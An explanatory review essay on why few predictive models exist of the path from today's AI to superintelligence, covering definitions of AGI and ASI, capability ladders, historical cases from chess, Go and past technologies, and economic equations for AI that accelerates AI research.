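# Modelling the steps from early AI to superintelligence: why few predictive models exist and what they would need

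## What a model of the path to superintelligence would have to predict

Researchers sort artificial intelligence (AI) by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. Narrow AI performs one task or a few related tasks, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive work about as well as people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work and, on some definitions, large organisations too.

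Many forecasters have predicted when AGI will arrive, but far fewer have modelled the stages leading to it and beyond it. A path model predicts the order, spacing and speed of the stages between today's AI and superintelligence, as well as when superintelligence will arrive.

### Where the path begins and ends

There is little dispute about what narrow AI means. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, defines it as AI for a specific task or family of tasks, which excels in its domain but cannot transfer what it has learned to others. AGI is harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One requires AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires the cognitive range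 of a well-educated adult, and a third is based only on consequences and requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

Definitions of superintelligence, the end of the path, also vary. In Sarma and colleagues' paraphrase, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes systems whose cognitive abilities substantially exceed human performance across virtually all domains. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues first published in June 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in perhaps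 a tenth of the time.

The definition limits human experts to 2010 technology because people perform better with better tools, and experts with no limit on their tools could in principle build an ASI first and hand the problem to it. Genewein and colleagues also considered counting a system as an ASI once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They decided against this test for two reasons. The bar could end up much higher if people can amplify their own abilities with AI, and the test could lead people to conclude wrongly that they would have no role left, when someone would still have to direct the ASI towards results that people find worthwhile.

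A system could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but fall well short of Google DeepMind's. Two forecasters who both expect "superintelligence by 2035" may be predicting events that happen years apart.

A model also has to define what counts as reaching a stage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right. The steps to superintelligence depend on capabilities, so a model of the path has to predict when those capabilities first exist.

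### Four things that people call models

The word "model" covers several different products in this field.

A date forecast gives the year in which some milestone will arrive, or a probability for each year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, for example, used quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI. It then projected when that much computation would become available, and its median forecast was around 2050. Even a detailed forecast of this kind can leave out the stages before and after its milestone.

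A scenario follows one possible course of events in detail. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, traces one path from the systems of that time to AI that automates AI research. Supporters of the method value it because critics have to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply, correctly, that a scenario can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

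A conditional theory of growth describes what follows if some assumption holds. The usual example is hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, but in hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the previous one, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty-four months. Genewein and colleagues discuss AI that speeds up AI research as a possible cause of such growth. They add that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and that friction in finite natural systems typically flattens the curve well before any such limit. The theory can be mathematically correct even if real AI development doesn't meet its conditions.

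Tom Davidson's 2023 model, developed at the funder Open Philanthropy, is a path model. Its inputs include the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency. It calculates how better AI and faster research reinforce each other, and produces a distribution over speeds of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of assumptions, going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace researchers may take a few years instead of decades.

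### What makes a model predictive

To make a prediction, a model of the path to superintelligence must start from measured quantities, include a rule for how they change and an estimate of its uncertainty, and imply results that could prove it wrong. Anyone can get a date without meeting these conditions by writing down equations that lead from today's AI to superintelligence and choosing values for the unknowns.

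Suppose a modeller publishes the claim that once AI can complete month-long software projects half the time, there is an 80% chance that AI able to do all the coding at an AI company will follow 6 to 18 months later. Outsiders would need a test for each milestone, and they would need to see the rule that produced the interval to know whether it was calculated or guessed. If three years passed without the second milestone, the claim would have failed. One failure would prove little, because the modeller allowed for a 20% chance of it. But if only eight of twenty such claims came true when the modeller expected sixteen, that would be strong evidence against the model.

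Three needs follow: a scale, a rule of change and scored predictions.

The scale has to measure how far AI has come and keep working above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is one of the more exact attempts. It divides human cognition into ten components, each weighted 10%. On this measure, according to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The reference point is a well-educated adult, so the scale stops roughly where the passage to superintelligence starts. A single total also hides how uneven AI is, since a system may write code at expert level but fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

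Genewein and colleagues avoid the human ceiling, in theory, by using the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real system. Genewein and colleagues use it to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, and they don't specify which scores would count as AGI or ASI.

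The rule of change must describe how a system moves from one position on the scale to a higher one over time. Errors in this rule compound quickly, as Genewein and colleagues' figures for effective compute show. Effective compute is the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the product from 11.25 down to 10. Ten years at that rate gives a factor of 10 billion. They also cite research that puts the algorithmic factor at about 6 a year. Using 6 instead of 3 would double yearly growth and multiply the ten-year result by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024.

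Even with an exact figure for compute, a model would still have to predict how capability depends on it. If compute grows exponentially, capability grows linearly when each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and exponentially when capability is proportional to compute. Research may also get harder as it advances. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between the help that AI gives to research and the growing effort that further progress demands. The outcome depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is hard to measure reliably in the early phase, when a forecast would be most useful.

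Finally, a model's predictions need to be scored. Nobody can properly score a forecast that doesn't give a probability, or one whose target people can't recognise when it arrives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. AGI and superintelligence are also one-time events, so forecasters cannot build up a record on them beforehand and have to be scored on nearer, clearer milestones. A good record on those milestones is useful, but it does not guarantee accuracy over the whole path.

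### Two ladders of stages

Most attempts at a scale of AI progress begin with a series of named stages. The best-known series is in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted in November 2023. One of its six guiding principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises them, is to focus on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. The paper grades performance mainly against skilled adults and records separately whether a system is narrow or general.

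| Level | Performance threshold |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional" in the fifth version of *Levels of AGI*. They classify autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, separately from level.

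The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places two narrow systems, the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, at Level 4. General systems were much lower. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that on this account the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". A system's placement can depend on who grades it. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, describe AlphaGo as superhuman in its domain, which would put it at Level 5.

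According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the framework treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and they propose five degrees based on the breadth of the tasks a system has mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification and that no formal procedure governs changes to the levels or to the choice of tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers themselves call the Levels a first step. They write that a lack of empirical grounding makes it difficult for researchers to communicate progress, and they propose a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for measurement.

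The AI Futures Project's ladder starts from the work of an AI company, because automating that work could speed up AI development itself. Its milestones are:

- automated coder (AC), AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company;
- superhuman AI researcher (SAR), AI that can take over all of AI research;
- top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), AI that matches or beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work; and
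- superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

Sarma and colleagues trace the TED-AI milestone to Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 work and note that the milestone includes adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

The steps on the two ladders do not correspond. An automated coder could be weak at everything except software, so it might arrive before or after a general system at Level 2. TED-AI requires much more than Level 2, which Genewein and colleagues simply call AGI. Their ASI lies beyond Level 5, since it has to outperform large groups of experts and not just every individual.

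Neither ladder contains any information about time. The definitions of levels 1 to 5 don't imply that the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile takes as long as the step from the 99th to beyond all humans. Between the same two rungs, human-level AI and superintelligence, Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff that takes decades to centuries, a moderate one that takes months to years and a fast one that takes minutes to days. The stages may also overlap, since Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. Turning a ladder into a path model requires a rule that links one rung to the next, which the AI Futures Project tries to supply with simulations.

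### How few validated models there are

Several models of the path to superintelligence have appeared since 2023, beginning with Davidson's, but there has been little validation of them. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI and its collaborators published GATE, which combines a forecast of AI capability with a model of the economy, and the AI Futures Project released a new model that December.

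Sarma and colleagues write that neither Cotra's nor Davidson's model has undergone systematic independent replication or adversarial stress-testing, and they later extend the point to influential forecasting models in general. Single teams or individuals usually build these models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test the effect of different assumptions. Such checks matter because the results are so sensitive to the inputs. Modest changes to the biological estimates can move Cotra's dates by decades, and Davidson's results depend mostly on uncertain assumptions about how much research AI can automate. Cotra's report drew detailed critiques, and later analysts have applied newer data to the existing models, but this is much less scrutiny than climate models have received from the large expert communities that have developed and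 tested them over decades.

Factual claims in the RAND review are worth tracing to their sources, because language models drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors directed, revised and checked it, including every reference. They report correcting invented papers, wrong dates and conflated concepts in the drafts, but at least one mix-up remained. A chapter on methods describes the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues using a definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The review's own summary gives the much stricter target of machines that outperform humans at every task.

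The claim about missing replication is harder to trace, since no single source can document an absence, and Sarma and colleagues state that their review was not systematic. But the claim is easy to test, because one thorough independent replication of Davidson's model, published before the review, would show that they were wrong about that model.

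## What past cases show: games, technologies and human evolution

People have watched machines progress from weak to superhuman performance only in individual tasks. Chess has the longest record, and Go has the best-known final stage, when programs overtook the best human players. Past technologies and human evolution are less direct comparisons.

### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. Only the difference between two ratings has a direct meaning. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 200 Elo points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

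The research group AI Impacts has collected the machine ratings in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The earliest is about 800, for a 1957 program, and comes from an unsourced chart. Other estimates for the 1950s and 1960s go up to about 1200. The data improve in 1984, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list begins. The association plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The first program to top its list had 1631 points, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

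AI Impacts gives two dates, nine years apart, for superhuman chess, one of the clearest milestones in AI. *Historic trends in chess AI* uses 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. AI Impacts also gives 2006, because one match doesn't prove a higher rating. That year the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, while Kasparov had the highest human rating at 2851.

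By July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish list had 3558 points. The average gain was therefore about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 from 1984 to 2006 and 47 from 2006 to 2020. Progress did not stop or speed up sharply at human level. AI Impacts found that the top rating rose almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress, and part of it came from faster computers that the testers introduced at about the same time as a new version of Rybka.

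Even so, someone in 1984 who extended the pace since 1957 would have expected programs to pass a rating of 2851 in about 2024, about 18 years after they did. A few more years of data from the Swedish list would have given a much better forecast. The straight-line growth in ratings also had more than one cause. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a hobbyist's test of old and new versions of the engine Stockfish, faster hardware accounted for 30–50% of the gain and better algorithms for the rest.

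Far above human level, the Elo scale becomes less informative. Stefan Pohl, who runs long engine tests, writes that engine ratings no longer correspond to human ones, and he simply fixes Stockfish 19's rating at 3905. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that if perfect play leads to a draw, ratings must have a ceiling, which he puts at about 4000. A ceiling is plausible, but its height depends on the rating list. CCRL (2026), a testing group, already rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions.

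Progress in Go was less even. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs played better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself and beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

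That is a lead of about 363 points by the Elo formula. Chess programs needed about six years to gain as much at their 1984–2006 pace. Points in different games aren't strictly comparable, but Go programs clearly improved quickly in the last stretch.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimated the time for AI to go from beginner level to the best human level in several tasks. Besides its chess and Go pages, the estimates come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, from Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). StarCraft is a real-time strategy game, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

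| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | The early rating has no known source |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | The program drew six games with the champion, who then withdrew through illness |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | The date of beginner level is uncertain |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | The end point is a strong professional, not the best player |
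| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Very few people supplied the human scores |

AI systems appear to have crossed the human range faster on ImageNet than in the slow cases, but the human range measured there is doubtful. A system gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. To set the beginner level, AI Impacts tested five people, whose accuracy ran from 74% to 89% with a median of 81%. The neural network AlexNet reached 84.7% in 2012, above the median but below the best of the five. The top human level came from one person who had practised on a few hundred images and reached 94.9%. A 2015 system reached 95.5%. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so the gap between these two human levels may be much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion.

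How far programs improve beyond human level also varies. Chess engines were still improving 14 years after they passed the best human rating, whereas draughts programs had no room left to improve after 13 years. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play from the starting position in draughts leads to a draw, and they worked out how to play perfectly from that position.

These durations are weak evidence about general AI. Two of them include decades when computers were slow and few people worked on the problem, so calendar years may be the wrong unit. Each program also learned only one task, while a single training run can now improve a general model at many. Such models have gone from low to near-perfect scores on some recent benchmarks in under two years. But the cases do show that the gap between a human beginner and a human champion can be large for a machine, and that lesson applies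 to general AI too.

### Why these paths could be charted

Adrien (2024) gives three reasons why chess suits the study of AI: its rules are stable, the Elo system compares machines with people, and the subject is narrow. Chess and Go also make exact feedback easy to get, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won.

General ability has no such common scale. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that there are many cognitive tasks and no good overall measure for comparing different kinds of mind. Ranking minds on a single line can also mislead. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that people place narrow AI below humans on such a line, even when the AI outperforms humans at its own task, because humans can do many other things.

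Records are incomplete even for single tasks. The project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to estimate more crossing times but changed direction, mostly for practical reasons. One problem was that developers had compared some programs only with experts, so there was no record of when those programs passed average people.

The tasks that make up general ability differ most in the feedback they provide. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, but a drug trial takes years, and experts may disagree about whether a research idea was any good. The history of AI in games should therefore be most useful for predicting progress in mathematics and parts of programming. It is a poor guide to how quickly AI will learn to choose research projects or manage an organisation.

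### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts also studied how often technologies jump ahead of their previous trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers, who were deliberately searching for jumps, collected about ninety suggestions from readers, friends and online searches, then looked for measures with usable data.

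They measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the previous rate:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / previous yearly gain − years since the last value

AI Impacts measured jumps in progress by how many years they were ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same comparison uses growth rates. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

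The study found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. One of these events was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight, but early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Some of the other jumps were more predictable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903 but couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI could follow the same pattern if a gradual improvement lets it complete whole research projects that previously needed human help at some step.

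About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 2% over twenty years. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But the yearly rate includes centuries in which little happened, so for a fast-moving field the share of progress is probably the better guide.

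The results also depend on which curve researchers expect the data to follow. The SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Anyone who expects AI to grow hyperbolically would therefore count fewer jumps in the same data.

The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, and neither had a jump of even ten years. This offers limited reassurance, because AI could transform research within months without producing a ten-year jump. At the 1984–2006 pace, a chess program that went from beginner to world champion overnight would have jumped about 35 years, which the study would not count as large. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ten-year jump would mean a ten-billion-fold increase on top of the trend. The study also left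 out Go, although AI Impacts had listed it as a particularly important case to check, according to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*.

Changes in the rate of progress may matter more to a path model than the jumps. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, modellers who have just missed a jump should also revise their forecast of the rate of progress after it.

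### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the only species known to have developed the general intelligence needed to build cities and spacecraft, yet they share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, says this gap in ability "lightly suggests a critical threshold" for intelligence. He compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. If he is right, a small improvement to an AI system could produce a very large gain.

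The economist Robin Hanson replies that culture explains much of the human advantage. People can copy what others have learned and pass it on, so knowledge accumulates over generations. The timing supports him, because people with roughly modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Most of the growth in human power therefore came without any comparable change in the brain. Culture spreads the gains over a much longer period but doesn't remove the threshold entirely, since some change in our ancestors must have made so much copying possible. Today's language models are trained on much of human culture, so they may already have part of this gain.

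Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a different objection, that evolution was not selecting for the abilities we now measure. Chimpanzees didn't survive by doing science or designing tools, so their weakness at both is poor evidence of how hard those abilities were to improve. AI companies work directly on skills that customers pay for, so they should find easy improvements sooner. Grace's data fit this argument loosely, because measures of a product's main purpose had fewer jumps than measures of its secondary features. The objection is weaker for abilities that appear as by-products of training, because developers may not have been looking for them.

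Yudkowsky also argues that AI should pass through the human range of intelligence quickly, because the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a human. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this with AI Impacts' finding that computers took decades to go from mediocre to brilliant in one field after another.

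AI Impacts offers harmful mutations as an explanation for why people with nearly the same brain design can differ greatly in ability. Each generation acquires new mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* therefore argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. The explanation doesn't show that the crossing will be slow either, because breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse whether or not the machine is easy to improve. AI Impacts also allows that AI which improves itself could cross the range much faster than past programs did.

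The evolutionary record cannot show how fast AI will progress. It contains only one transition to human-level intelligence and no measured scale of intelligence, and there is no way to convert generations of natural selection into years of engineering. The record also stops at human level, so it has no example of the last stage, from general intelligence to superintelligence.

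## Equations for AI that improves AI

Researchers have no past example of general intelligence becoming superintelligence, so they have turned to theory. Most of it concerns one mechanism, in which AI does AI research and each improvement helps produce the next.

### From Good's claim to a question about returns

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as an example of treating the full automation of AI research as enough to cause an explosion. Full automation may not be enough, because each improvement could make the next one harder to find, or the machines could run short of something that thinking can't supply, such as computer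 chips.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames Good's claim as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence results when an AI uses its intelligence to improve AI. Yudkowsky noted that researchers had made very little attempt to formalize the claim. He proposed that each side in the debate write down the curve of returns it expects, so that historical observations, including the progress of chess programs, could prove it wrong.

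A year later Nick Bostrom offered a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Once AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power grows with the AI's intelligence. A fast takeoff follows if recalcitrance stays low.

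Nobody can calculate this ratio, because its terms have no units. Suppose an AI gains ten points a year on some test while its developers put in the same effort each year. Measured in points, recalcitrance is constant. If a researcher instead counts every ten points as a doubling of intelligence, the same AI doubles in intelligence every year and its recalcitrance halves every year. There is also no way to measure recalcitrance separately from effort and progress, and calculating it by dividing effort by progress makes the formula true whatever happens.

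### The law of motion

Economists get round part of this problem by starting with software efficiency instead of intelligence. If new software does the same work with half the computing power, the software level, A, has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which in its usual form is:

growth rate of A = k · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, and raises it by less if λ is below 1, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from a given effort.

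While people do the research, software efficiency A grows steadily only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort S then produces λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the returns to research, r.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. Putting A in place of S gives:

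growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, progress slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows the results when λ is 1, with total times given as multiples of the first doubling.

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
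|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 25 | No limit |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the tipping point with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress has sped up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress has slowed. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as the work needed for each doubling grows by less than the workforce does.

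r alone doesn't determine the speed. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first. The length of the first doubling is a separate unknown. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and suggests a doubling time of roughly a month or two once AI can do all the research.

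Progress can also be fast with r below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Why the result is not infinite

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with infinitely many doublings in a finite time. This result assumes that λ and β never change and that only research effort takes time. With r at 1.25 and a first doubling of one month, the 31st doubling would take about 11 hours and the 51st about 42 minutes. In those 42 minutes, AI researchers would have to invent, test and deploy software twice as efficient as anything before it.

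Training time would become a constraint much earlier, because developers of the most powerful systems often spend months training each one. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and a factor of 10 to build a better system. Each run could then be shorter than the last, but developers would give up some potential capability each time.

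Software must also have a limit to what it can achieve on a fixed set of chips. As software approaches that limit, r falls towards zero and the curve levels off into an S shape. Forethought sees no good reason why the limit should lie just above human level, since the first AI able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that software could improve beyond that point, but nobody has measured by how much. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, modelled the distance to the limit but wrote that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They based their estimate of that distance on interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain. In a reply to a reader, one of them accepted that a much wider range would be fair.

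Acceleration could also stop well below the physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the software while another part limits the overall gain. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only about half. Parts that are already efficient can't improve much. A process running at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can improve only by a factor of two.

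### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over any research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI has done this for several kinds of software, and Forethought reports these central estimates:

| Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
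| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for problems in formal logic | 3.5 |

For computer vision, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data allow both outcomes. The true uncertainty is wider because Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, whose average ability may have changed. Epoch's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also describes frequent measurements of software research over time as rare. The central estimate for chess, which has a long record, is below 1.

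In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. They describe the measures of research input and output as very imperfect.

Computer hardware shows that r can be high even when research gets much harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Forethought reports an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, though it says this may be somewhat too high. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion.

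Forethought's best guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4. This starts from estimates like those in the table, which leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Forethought raises the estimates because each of these might increase r by up to a factor of two. If the stock of chips stays fixed, it lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because growing hardware may have made many past discoveries possible.

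These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to determine the answer. The final range runs from half to twice the critical value. The estimates also don't independently confirm one another, since Davidson and Houlden write that both Forethought papers draw heavily on work that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

Epoch's vision estimate is for the efficiency of training a system, but the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the efficiency of running a system. Better training can make each researcher more capable, so the estimate is relevant, but it isn't the quantity the equation requires.

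### Whether computing power would hold research back

The law of motion has only one kind of research effort, but AI companies use both researchers and experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI supplies millions of extra researchers but no extra chips, the outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so researchers with few chips could still make progress by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so extra researchers eventually have to wait for chips.

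Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies when AI can replace human researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research. With a weight of one half, r has to be above 2.
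- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that improvements must get easier to find as software advances.

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because it would also let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion without help from AI.

They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline version, the input is the amount of compute and σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

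The results differ because the largest models grew so much that full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became much cheaper.

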